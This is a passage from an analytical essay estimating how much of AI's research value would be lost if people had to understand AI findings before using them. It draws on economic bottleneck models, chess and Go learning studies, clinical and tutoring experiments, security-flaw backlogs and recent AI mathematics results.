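*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones 2025) applies the idea of weak links to research. Its parameter θ measures how strongly the weakest tasks hold back progress, with lower values meaning stronger bottlenecks. Amdahl's law corresponds to θ = −1, or σ = 0.5 in the earlier formula. An earlier study Jones coauthored estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found a median of about −1. That estimate comes from comparing teams of people, so it may not hold for machines.

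At θ = −1, infinitely capable AI can multiply the progress that each research dollar buys by at most 1/c², where c is the share of current research spending that goes to tasks AI cannot improve. About two thirds of R&D spending goes to labor. If AI perfected all the equipment but replaced no researchers, c would be 2/3 and progress would be at most 2.25 times as fast. If AI also took over a quarter of the researchers' tasks, c would be 1/2 and the limit would be 4. If it took over 90% of their tasks, c would be 1/15 and the limit would be 225.

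The square makes these limits higher than those from Amdahl's law. When AI makes some tasks almost free, a laboratory can spend the money it saves on the remaining tasks. Progress therefore speeds up both because the automated tasks no longer hold it back and because the laboratory can hire more people for the rest.

His formula can also include a requirement for human understanding. Let g be the share of current research spending that people would need to meet it. The requirement lowers the limit from 1/c² to 1/(c + g)², so the retained share is (c/(c + g))². If c = 0.2 and g = 0.1, research could become 25 times as productive without the requirement and about 11 times as productive with it, a loss of 56%. Amdahl's law with the same shares gives a loss of 33%.

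The two results differ because they measure different things. A laboratory with more money can run more five-year trials at once, but it cannot finish any of them in one year. Amdahl's law is therefore better for estimating when a particular patient will get a particular drug, while the squared formula is better for estimating how many drugs a research budget will produce, as long as extra scientists can study extra discoveries equally well.

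Benjamin Jones also describes a "double bottleneck," in which slow tasks hold back each field and slow fields hold back the economy. For example, healthier hearts extend life less if people still die of cancer. Large losses in fields where AI could otherwise advance very quickly, such as mathematics, therefore matter less to the economy. If drug trials and construction limit the economy, slower mathematics may have little effect on income for a long time, though it may still have a large effect on mathematics itself.

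Some economists assume weaker bottlenecks. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in a chapter also called *AI in Science*, divide research into four stages: finding a question, forming an idea, designing something to test, and testing it. They multiply the productivity of the four stages to get overall productivity. If AI made three stages ten times as productive and left the fourth unchanged, research would be 1,000 times as productive under their formula. Under Amdahl's law, it would be only about three times as fast if the four stages had originally taken equal time.

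The formula multiplies the productivity of each stage. If people could use only the designs they understood, and this halved productivity at the design stage, total productivity would also halve, however slow testing was. In the earlier examples, the time needed to test on mice and patients limited the effect of such a loss. That is a reason to doubt the formula for research limited by the speed of trials, which better ideas don't shorten. The formula fits better when a good design raises the chance that each test succeeds, because a laboratory then gets more drugs from the same number of trials.

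Agrawal, McHale and Oettl assume that people will remain indispensable for some judgments over roughly the next ten years, particularly where data are scarce. If this is correct, part of the delay would exist even without the requirement, and V would be smaller. They describe one study in which people turned a model's knowledge into a concept they could use. An algorithm could predict from defendants' photographs which defendants judges would detain before trial. Researchers used it to alter the photographs to make release more likely, then asked people to describe what had changed. People noticed that the altered faces looked better groomed and fuller. The researchers could then test those two ideas without relying on the algorithm.

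### Choosing what to understand

People who understand half of AI's findings may keep more or less than half of their value. If a few findings are worth far more than the rest, people could keep most of the value by understanding only those few.

A Pareto distribution describes this kind of concentration. The probability that a finding is worth more than x is (m/x)^α, where m is the smallest possible value and the exponent α is greater than 1. A lower α means that the best findings hold more of the total. To be in the top fraction p, a finding must be worth at least m·p^(−1/α), and findings above any threshold are worth α/(α − 1) times the threshold on average. Multiplying that average by p and dividing by the average value of all findings gives the share of the total that the top fraction holds:

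p^(1 − 1/α).

If the value of findings follows a Pareto distribution with α = 1.16, the best 20% of findings account for 80% of the value, and the best 1% account for about 53%. With α = 2, the best 1% account for only 10%. Amodei's guess that about one discovery a year drives more than half of progress in biology implies a distribution at least as concentrated as one with α = 1.16.

This could greatly reduce the loss. Suppose AI produces 10,000 findings a year and scientists can understand 100 of them. If they choose at random, u is about 0.01 on average. If they choose the best 100, u is 0.53 at α = 1.16. With a = 0.6, d = 0.8 and r = 0, the retained share rises from 0.3% to 17%. That 17% is slightly higher than the share in the first accounting example, which assumed that people understood half of everything.

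But scientists can do this only if they can rank findings before they understand them, and a rough ranking is much less useful than a precise one. Suppose they can identify the top 10% but cannot tell which of those 1,000 findings are best. At α = 1.16, the top 10% hold about 73% of the value. If scientists pick 100 of the 1,000 at random, they keep about 7% of the total value on average, compared with 53% under a perfect ranking. At α = 2, they keep about 3% instead of 10%. A more concentrated distribution increases both the possible gain and the loss from missing the very best findings.

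People can see some signs of a finding's value without an explanation. Mathematicians can tell that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would deserve attention because thousands of papers depend on the hypothesis. Heidari and Mohseni propose explaining findings first if failure would be costly or hard to reverse, if many other findings depend on them, or if they affect what people decide to pursue. People can often judge the first two from how others use a finding. But this works better for discoveries already in use than for new ones, because under the requirement nobody could build on a new finding until somebody understood it, so there would be less use to observe.

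An AI could do the ranking instead, as with the drug candidates. This would meet the requirement if people used the ranking only to decide what to read, but a poor ranking could hide the most valuable findings. If the best 1% of findings were so hard to understand that people could never grasp half of their value, even a perfect ranking would give people about 26% of the total value from those findings instead of 53%.

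### The inputs that move the answer most

In the first accounting example, where the retained share is 16%, r has the largest effect. Raising it from 0 to 0.9 increases the retained share to 70%. Raising u from 0.1 to 0.9 increases the share from 3% to 29%, and lowering a from 0.8 to 0.2 increases it from 8% to 32%. Delay matters less. Even if d were 1, the retained share would be only 20%, because people would still understand just half of the knowledge and recover none of the other work.

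For a single project, the result depends only on the ratio of h to b. Faster trials can make the result worse even if people understand AI as well as before. Over several decades, the result depends most on whether people can keep getting faster at understanding, since even a small task that never speeds up can eventually hold back everything else. A ranking's value depends on how well it separates the best findings from the merely good ones.

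Some of these inputs are also easier to study now than others. Estimates of r and of long-run growth depend on systems that nobody has built yet, but u depends partly on how well people learn from existing AI, which experiments can test.

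## How much of what AI knows people can learn and use

The models used an assumed value for u, the share of AI's knowledge that people could come to understand. Board games give the clearest evidence about u, because programs have beaten the best players for years and professionals have strong reasons to learn from the programs.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched its internals for ideas that human players lacked, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters. This resembles microscope AI, except that AlphaZero is an agent within chess rather than a pure predictor.

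AlphaZero combines a neural network, which judges positions and suggests moves, with a search that looks ahead along possible continuations. For each position, the network computes long lists of numbers. The researchers represented a concept as another list, v, which measures how strongly some idea is present in a position. To find one, they compared a continuation that AlphaZero preferred with a worse one from the same search, and looked for a v that satisfied

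v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t,

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's numbers at step t of the better and worse continuations. The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Many lists can satisfy this condition, so the researchers chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which tends to make most of them zero and leaves a simpler concept. For things that AlphaZero was trying to avoid, they reversed the inequality. They used positions where two versions of AlphaZero of different strength disagreed about the best move, because these were likely to involve ideas it had learned late in training.

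The researchers then filtered the candidate concepts for teachability and novelty. To test teachability, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions, tested it on others, and compared the results with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. To test novelty, they tried to reconstruct each remaining concept from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns consistently gave the smaller error, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

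Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both filters, but that is not an estimate of u. Many of the rejected candidates were familiar ideas or applied to only one position. Passing the novelty test also shows only that a concept fits a sample of human games poorly, so some grandmaster may already have known it.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, names the four players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles without any description of the concepts, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

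| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two.

In one of the successful concepts, AlphaZero moved a bishop to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated the bishop to e3. The grandmaster had wanted to play it to e3 immediately. But the pawn move weakens Black's king, which lets White sacrifice the queen later for a long-term advantage. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster found none of AlphaZero's four moves for this concept before studying it and two afterwards. A player who sees that the plan works because of the pawn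 on h6 has met the understanding requirement, at least for that position. The researchers themselves had trouble describing what all the positions sharing a concept had in common.

The study had only four players and no comparison group, so the gains could have other causes. The second set of puzzles might have been easier, or the players might have learned only to look for strange moves. The researchers call the study a proof of concept. They also taught only ideas that another AI could learn, so the result is little evidence of whether people could learn the rest of AlphaZero's knowledge, including the alien concepts that Olah's curve predicts.

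After studying, the players still missed more than half of the puzzles. According to the 2023 version, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another, perhaps because they trusted familiar strategies more. They might have done better with more time or a chance to try moves against AlphaZero and see its replies.

### What Go professionals learned

Go offers a much larger sample over a longer period. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analyzed more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. It used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to compare the chance of winning after each move with the chance after the move KataGo would have chosen. The quality of play barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol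 in March 2016 and other superhuman programs followed.

Players also became more original. In each game, the researchers found the first move that produced a sequence that had not appeared before in their records. These new moves began to come earlier in the game, and they got better. Before superhuman AI, new moves scored about 0.61 points lower on the researchers' quality index than familiar moves. Afterwards the difference was about 0.09, even though familiar moves had also improved, by 0.60 points.

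Players could have achieved some of this by memorizing the programs' moves, but three findings suggest that they also learned something more general:

- About 60% of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and the quality of these moves rose too.
- Play improved between moves 21 and 50, although 99% of games had reached a new sequence by move 21.
- Players responded better when an opponent departed from the program's recommended line, where a memorized sequence would no longer have helped.

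The timing alone does not prove that AI caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* describes better evidence from players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to a free program similar to AlphaGo. They did not improve significantly, while players with access did. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) reports that players seem to have benefited from observing the AI's reasoning processes. Players can learn more when they see the continuations a program considered than when they see only its move.

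Some of the new knowledge became standard. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver, one of AlphaGo's developers, on the corner patterns known as joseki. AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned without human games, first rediscovered the joseki that people had refined over many centuries, then replaced some with its own. Top players now study and use the new ones.

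But the gains seem to have leveled off quickly. *Computers and chess masters* cites a study by Choi and colleagues in which the quality of individual moves rose by more than half a percentage point within a year of a free program's release in early 2017. It leveled off in less than two years, at about two percentage points above the old level. Younger players improved much more than older ones. The plateau could mean that professionals had learned most of what they could, or that learning more would not have helped them beat one another.

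### When people keep a machine's idea

Go players learn partly from each other, so an idea can outlast their contact with the program that found it. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues tested this with 1,155 people in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2026). Participants chose ten moves through a network whose links added or subtracted points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each. A learning program found it in less than five minutes by practicing on 1,000 networks. Only one of the 600 people in groups without machines found it.

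The researchers then set up 15 groups in which three machines joined five people in the first generation. Four generations of eight people followed, and each person could choose someone from the previous generation to learn from. People saw the candidates' average scores but not whether they were machines. In nine of the 15 groups, people kept using the machines' strategy through the last generation. In the other six, the strategy lasted for a while and then disappeared.

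About 30% to 50% of participants in each later generation described the strategy in writing, so many people could put it into words, not just copy it. However, the researchers had designed the task so that the best strategy was hard to find, easy to learn and clearly better. Such a strategy, like gene editing with CRISPR, is a favorable case for the understanding requirement. Brinkmann and colleagues contrast this with AlphaFold, which has not yet given people new intuitions about how proteins fold.

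Scores also told participants whom to copy, a guide that scientists often lack when they choose which of an AI's ideas to study.

### The gap that remains in chess

Grandmasters have learned from programs for decades, but the programs are still far ahead. Chess players measure the difference with Elo ratings. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

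counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. Equal players each expect 0.5. A 75-point lead, the difference between the two versions of AlphaZero that the researchers compared, gives about 0.61. The 2023 version of their paper gives 0.68, which does not match the standard formula.

Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human player, has a rating of about 2840. CCRL, a group that tests chess programs against one another, rates the program Stockfish at about 3650. The difference is 810 points, so the Elo formula gives Carlsen an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^2.025), or about 0.009 per game. Over 100 games, that is about one point, equivalent to two draws and 98 losses.

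This is only a rough guide, because an Elo rating reflects results within one pool of players, and Carlsen earned his against people while Stockfish earned its against other programs. CCRL could add 200 points to every program's rating without changing any prediction about games between programs, but Carlsen's expected score against Stockfish would fall from about 0.9 points in 100 games to 0.3. If CCRL subtracted 200 points instead, his expected score would rise to almost 3. Only many games between top human players and top programs could link the two scales properly, and the result would still depend on the time limits and the computer the program ran on.

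The gap also overstates how much chess knowledge people lack, because Elo ratings cannot separate knowledge from the ability to calculate. Schut and colleagues distinguish superhuman knowledge from the computing power that lets a program examine far more continuations than a person can. If a player learned every concept in AlphaZero, the program would still calculate faster, never tire and make fewer slips. In the accounting model, lost knowledge lowers *u*, while the lost ability to calculate belongs mostly to *a*, the value that people cannot get by learning.

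Programs also keep improving. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports that AlphaGo Master beat Ke Jie, the world's top Go player, 3–0 in 2017, and that AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 a few months later. The second score implies a gap of about 360 Elo points. People can therefore learn steadily from AI and still understand a shrinking share of what it knows.

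### Discoveries from inside scientific models

Researchers have also begun to extract knowledge from models of biology. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2025) studied a network trained to predict missing parts of protein sequences. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the first one's activity as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They found up to 2,548 features per layer that corresponded to known biological concepts, such as the sites where proteins bind other molecules. Individual neurons were much harder to interpret, and at most 46 per layer matched a known concept.

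The extracted features mostly matched what biologists already knew, because researchers judged whether a feature was meaningful by comparing it with known concepts. But some features appeared in proteins whose database entries did not list the matching property, which suggested that the entries were incomplete. So a feature can give biologists a specific claim to check even when it represents a familiar concept.

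A 2026 result comes closer to a new discovery. Goodfire, an interpretability company, worked with the biotechnology company Prima Mente on a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. They found that the model relied heavily on the lengths of the fragments, which they describe as a new class of marker for the disease. Laboratories can measure fragment length without the model, so people can use the finding directly. Researchers do not yet fully understand why the disease would change these lengths, and a strict requirement to understand the marker before using it might make people wait for that explanation. Other researchers need to confirm the marker in more patients, particularly since Goodfire has a commercial interest in showing that interpretability works.

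*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) explains why such results are still hard to get. Sparse autoencoders lose information. When researchers replaced part of GPT-4's internal activity with an autoencoder's reconstruction, the model performed only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The lost information clearly affected the model's performance, and it could contain a discovery.

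Current methods also usually assume that a network represents each concept as a direction in its activity, as the chess study did, so they can miss concepts that take another form. Researchers often label a feature by looking at the examples that activate it most strongly, but a label that fits those examples can be wrong about what the feature does on others. In chess, researchers could test a concept by checking whether it helped someone find better moves, but a biologist may need months of experiments to test a feature that matches nothing in the textbooks.

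### People who decide with AI's help

How much people gain from what an AI knows also depends on whether they use what it tells them. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Together they tended to do better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, and results were better in tasks that involved creating something. Explaining the AI's answer to people made no clear difference.

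In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those with only the usual references scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Access to the model therefore gained doctors about 2 of a possible 16 points, which would be a retained share of one eighth.

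But when the same group asked 92 doctors how they would manage patients' care, those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it and about as high as GPT-4 alone, so having a person make the final decision lowered scores little or not at all.

How a system presents its answer can also matter a great deal. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues (2025) had 70 clinicians and a customized GPT system diagnose cases independently. The system then summarized where the two agreed and disagreed. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, compared with 75% for those who used traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, so seeing its opinion first closed about two thirds of the gap between traditional resources and the AI, though the trial was too small to reliably distinguish these clinicians' score from the AI's.

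People without medical training did much worse. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025), 1,298 members of the public tried to identify the likely condition in written scenarios. When language models were given the scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used whatever sources they liked. Participants often left out important details or failed to pick the right answer from the model's suggestions.

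These studies do not test the understanding requirement, because participants could accept an answer without knowing why it was right. If they had been required to understand each of the AI's answers, they could have used fewer of them. But participants had only a short time with each case, and people who had spent months studying what a model had learned might use it better. The models also came from 2024 or earlier. A newer model would probably score higher alone, and doctors who overruled it as often as before would then lose more by doing so.

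### AI as a teacher

AI might raise u by explaining knowledge more clearly than people can. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tested this with tacit knowledge, the know-how that experts use but struggle to put into words. They gave GPT-4o a set of 320 conversations between mathematics tutors and young students, each with an experienced teacher's response to the student's mistake. They asked it to work out the steps the teachers were following, then compared its account with one that earlier researchers had obtained by interviewing expert tutors.

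People with no experience of tutoring mathematics then read one of the accounts, or none, and wrote responses to other mistakes. GPT-4o scored the responses from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring. Without guidance, novices scored 0.84 points lower than experts on average. The gap was 0.43 with the experts' account and −0.09, or practically zero, with the model's. The model's account helped this much only when the model had been given the teachers' responses and the number of steps was not fixed. When the model worked without those responses, or had to fit its account into three steps like the experts', novices did about as well as those who read the experts' account.

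The advantage was mainly in how caring the responses were. Novices who used the model's account had instructions to acknowledge a student's effort and end with encouragement, while the experts had listed encouragement as one option among many. Neither account made the responses clearly more useful than the other did. Because the knowledge came from human teachers, the study shows that a language model can explain what people know, but not that it can explain what only an AI knows. A similar method might still help with AlphaZero, using its moves in place of the teachers' responses.

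How people use an AI teacher affects what they learn. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026) describes an experiment with more than 6,000 middle-school students, some of whom had an AI tutor while they practiced mathematics. The students with AI progressed more slowly and attempted fewer questions. FutureEd's *From the Field* reports that those who also had to master one skill before moving to the next spent the most time per question and were more likely to get the next question right after a mistake. The slower pace may have helped them learn. Under the understanding requirement, better teaching could therefore raise u while leaving the delay unchanged or even lengthening it.

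Students can also use AI to avoid learning. FutureEd describes research by Rismanchian and colleagues on supervised placement tests. Students answered about 80% of certain word problems correctly before ChatGPT appeared and about 60% afterwards. Scores on graphing problems, which were harder to hand over to ChatGPT, did not fall. On unsupervised tests, scores on the word problems rose. Anyone certifying that people understood an AI's discovery would need to test them without the AI.

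Researchers with a stronger motive to learn report better experiences. Freedman (2026) writes in *Mathematicians* that AI has made mathematicians study harder than they have since school, because it draws on every field and they have to keep up. His personal advice to people who work on hard problems is to have AI teach them everything it can until it gets stuck. Freedman works at Harvard and at Logical Intelligence, an AI company.

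dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, puts a number on the benefit. The pseudonymous writer estimates that AI makes them about 50% more productive at mathematics, although it can often do in minutes what would have taken them hours. They still have to think of theorems, organize the material and make it clear, and AI remains weak at some of these steps. They also count understanding the result as a minimum condition for doing mathematics at all, so the estimate describes work that already meets the requirement.

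A 50% gain in speed means a project takes two thirds of its former time. By Amdahl's law, if AI achieved this by making some steps instant and changing nothing else, those steps would have taken a third of the original time. The 50% figure is one person's impression, and understanding is only part of the remaining two thirds. dynomight expects that mathematicians could go "a lot" faster with a person still in the loop if they changed how they work instead of automating parts of the old routine. dynomight compares this to very cheap batteries, which would lead people to redesign the whole energy system and not just pay less for batteries.

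## Which fields would lose most

Fields differ in how much people have to learn before they can benefit from AI. Four tests help to predict how much of AI's value a field would lose under the understanding requirement:

- Can people use the product without the explanation? A patient can benefit from a pill that nobody can explain, but a judge's ruling is worth little without its reasons.
- How many decisions does the field need, and how fast? A month of study is affordable before a decision that comes up once in ten years, but not before one that comes up every hour.
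- Can people test results cheaply? If they can, they could safely use results they do not understand, so making them wait costs more. If they can't, few people would risk using an unexplained result even without the requirement.
- How long do other delays last? By the formula h/(b + h), time spent on understanding matters little when trials or construction take up most of a project anyway.

The number of new discoveries people have to understand matters more than the number of decisions, because one understood rule can settle millions of decisions.

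How much testing a machine needs depends on how rare a dangerous failure must be. If a machine fails with probability p each time, the chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% when n is about 3/p. To be reasonably confident that a warehouse robot drops fewer than one parcel in 1,000, its owner needs about 3,000 picks without a drop, which might take a few days. To be equally confident that a surgical robot makes a fatal mistake in fewer than one operation in 100,000, a hospital would need about 300,000 operations without a fatal mistake.

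### Routine work, robots and fast control

Routine work accounts for most of AI's value in Epoch AI's estimate, but its place in the ranking depends on whether learned skills count as discoveries. The loss would be small unless they do, in which case the requirement would rule out much of office automation, including a model that learned from millions of examples to answer customers' complaints. Microscope AI would lose nearly all of this value either way.

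Robots depend on learned skills even more. A walking robot may correct its balance hundreds of times a second, while a person takes about a fifth of a second to react. Nobody could approve each correction, so people would have to understand the controller as a whole before switching it on.

For decades, engineers have been able to write down the equations of simple machines and prove, for example, that an elevator will stop at the right floor. The loss from requiring human understanding is therefore the difference in performance between a learned controller and the best one that people can design and explain. This loss is probably close to zero for elevators and very large for a robot that folds laundry, because cloth bends in too many ways for anyone to write rules covering them all.

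People cannot explain many of their own skills either. Cyclists usually can't say how they stay upright, and examiners license drivers after watching them drive, so the requirement looks stricter for machines than for people. One reason is that a fault in a program can affect every car that runs it on the same day, whereas a fault in one driver endangers the people around one car.

### Software and security flaws

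Anthropic's engineers already receive far more code than they could have written. Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026) that, according to a securities filing, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, and engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line.

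Suppose reading code well enough to understand it takes a tenth as long as writing it. An engineer who spent the same hours on code as in 2024, but had to understand all of it, could handle at most ten times the 2024 volume. That limit would cut current output by more than three quarters. The loss of value would be smaller, since longer programs are not always better and much code repeats familiar patterns. Programmers also use libraries they have never read. Formal proofs that a program meets its specification could replace some of the reading.

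Security gives better evidence, because anyone can compare the number of flaws that AI has found with the number that people have fixed. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which uses its strongest models to look for flaws in important software. By 2 November the project had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Anthropic had entered 7,349 of them in a public ledger, which Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck sorted as follows:

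| Status in the ledger | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

Maintainers, often volunteers, look after open-source software. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic had recorded nearly 12,000 new findings since September but only 15 more fixes.

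The figure of 217 undercounts repairs. The German site KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 flaws as patched, including some whose maintainers never replied to the report. By that count, people had fixed about 12% of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The ledger also omits fixes by companies such as Microsoft and Cisco, which use the model on their own software. VulnCheck sells data on security flaws, which may explain its harsh tone.

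Even 12% leaves a large backlog, and limited reviewer time is a major cause. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company's models had found more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities by October, and that people had reviewed about 6,000 of them. The company described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings." The reviewers mostly check whether a flaw is real, so the checking rule would cause the same backlog unless software could do the checking, for example by attacking a copy of the program.

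Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes a service that sends reports to projects that ask for them, without a check by Anthropic's own reviewers. The company has sent nearly 5,000 reports in bulk this way, and the maintainers have to sort them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports through Glasswing. Poireault recounts that Stenberg analyzed 34 and concluded that 19 were not security flaws. He had confirmed six, all of low severity.

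Letting AI write the repairs does not yet remove the problem. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious and complicated flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw and did not wrongly change the program's behavior. Few patches met this standard. Some blocked one way to exploit the flaw but left others open, and some passed the tests without removing the underlying cause. An engineer who knew why the flaw existed might have noticed these failures. The researchers work for 1Password, a security company, and newer models may do better, but the results suggest that V in this field is lower than one would estimate from the number of discovered flaws.

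Careful explanation can raise the share of flaws that people fix without raising the total number fixed. KIberblick runs its own small project, which checks every finding and sends the maintainer evidence that the flaw is real. Maintainers have fixed 96 of the 120 flaws it reported, or 80%. Glasswing's rate is much lower, but its 629 patches are more than six times as many.

People also have less and less time for this work. Security researchers usually give maintainers a fixed period to repair a flaw before they publish it. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced that the company would cut this period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January 2027. The old period was based on the assumptions that fixes moved at "human speed" and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw. Now, when one model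 finds a flaw, another model is increasingly likely to find it too. Attackers have no reason to follow the understanding requirement, so a maintainer who spends two months studying a flaw may not finish before an attack.

Most flaws would do little harm in that time. VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers were known to have exploited only two. Operators of power stations and similar infrastructure also can't always install a patch within 45 days, so a few days of study may make no difference to them.

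### Faster algorithms

An algorithm seems ideal for use without an explanation, because a programmer can run it, time it and compare its answers with the old algorithm's. OpenAI's results of autumn 2026 were very important theoretically, but they would have had little practical benefit even if everyone had adopted them immediately.

The best-known example concerns matrix multiplication, an operation computers constantly use to combine two square grids of numbers. The schoolbook method needs about n³ multiplications for grids with n rows. The exponent ω is the smallest power of n that any method can approach. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, recounts that Volker Strassen showed in 1969 that ω is at most about 2.81, that decades of work lowered this bound to about 2.371, and that many researchers expected ω to be 2. On 2 October OpenAI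 released a proof that 9/4, or 2.25, is achievable over the complex numbers. On 24 November it released a proof that no method can do better, so ω is exactly 9/4.

For grids with 10,000 rows, lowering the exponent from 2.371 to 2.25 would reduce the work by a factor of 10,000^0.121, or about 3, if the two methods had the same overheads, but they do not. Exponents describe how the work grows as grids become extremely large, and the methods behind the 2.371 figure were already impractical on real computers. Maier concludes that the new result would not change practical computing.

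The understanding requirement would also have delayed the faster method only briefly. Several researchers soon found their own proofs of the October result, including a constructive one by Rafael Pass. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explained the result 25 days after its release. The November proof may take much longer to understand, because it is 111 pages long and relies on other new manuscripts.

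Checking that proof was quicker. By 5 December, Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) had rebuilt the Lean version from scratch and run it through two separate checking programs. But these checks did not reveal everything of value in the paper. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two outside mathematicians who read the proof found a second major result, which nobody at OpenAI had noticed. It shows that the size of the circuit needed to decide whether all the items in a list are different must grow faster than the length of the list, the first such result for a problem of this kind. People had to read the proof to find this, but others could already use the main theorem while they did so.

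OpenAI's results on linear programming, released the same day, also show how people can use a theorem before they understand it. Linear programming finds the best plan under limits that are straight-line relationships, such as the cheapest mix of animal feeds that contains enough of each nutrient. The limits form a many-sided shape, and the best plan lies at one of its corners. The simplex method searches for it by moving along the edges from corner to corner. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture was that a short path along the edges always connects any two corners, with a length that grows no faster than some fixed power of the shape's dimension and number of sides. OpenAI's model disproved this.

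In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts accepted the proof without having looked at it, because Lean had certified it, and then drew a new conclusion from it. Programmers often shift the limits of a problem slightly before running the simplex method, and earlier work had proved that this version finishes in a reasonable number of steps. The plain version sometimes can't, so the shift provably helps. Under the understanding requirement, nobody could have drawn that conclusion until somebody had studied the proof.

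The practical loss from waiting would have been tiny. Huiberts reports that the smallest shape constructed in the proof against the polynomial Hirsch conjecture has about 10^(10^19) dimensions, and real simplex programs use many tricks that the conjecture doesn't cover. OpenAI also released a linear programming method whose number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the input numbers have. Theorists had sought such a method for decades, but existing programs already solve very large problems quickly, so the new one need not be faster in practice. Specialists have started to study these results. Kalai, who led a public collaboration on the Hirsch problem in 2010, mentions in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026) that Jesus De Loera is planning an online seminar on them.

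The requirement could be far more expensive when applied to a practical algorithm. If AI found a way to do a common calculation with 5% less computing, data centers could test it in an afternoon and start saving electricity the same week. They would lose those savings for every year they had to wait for people to work out why it was faster.

### Proteins and drugs

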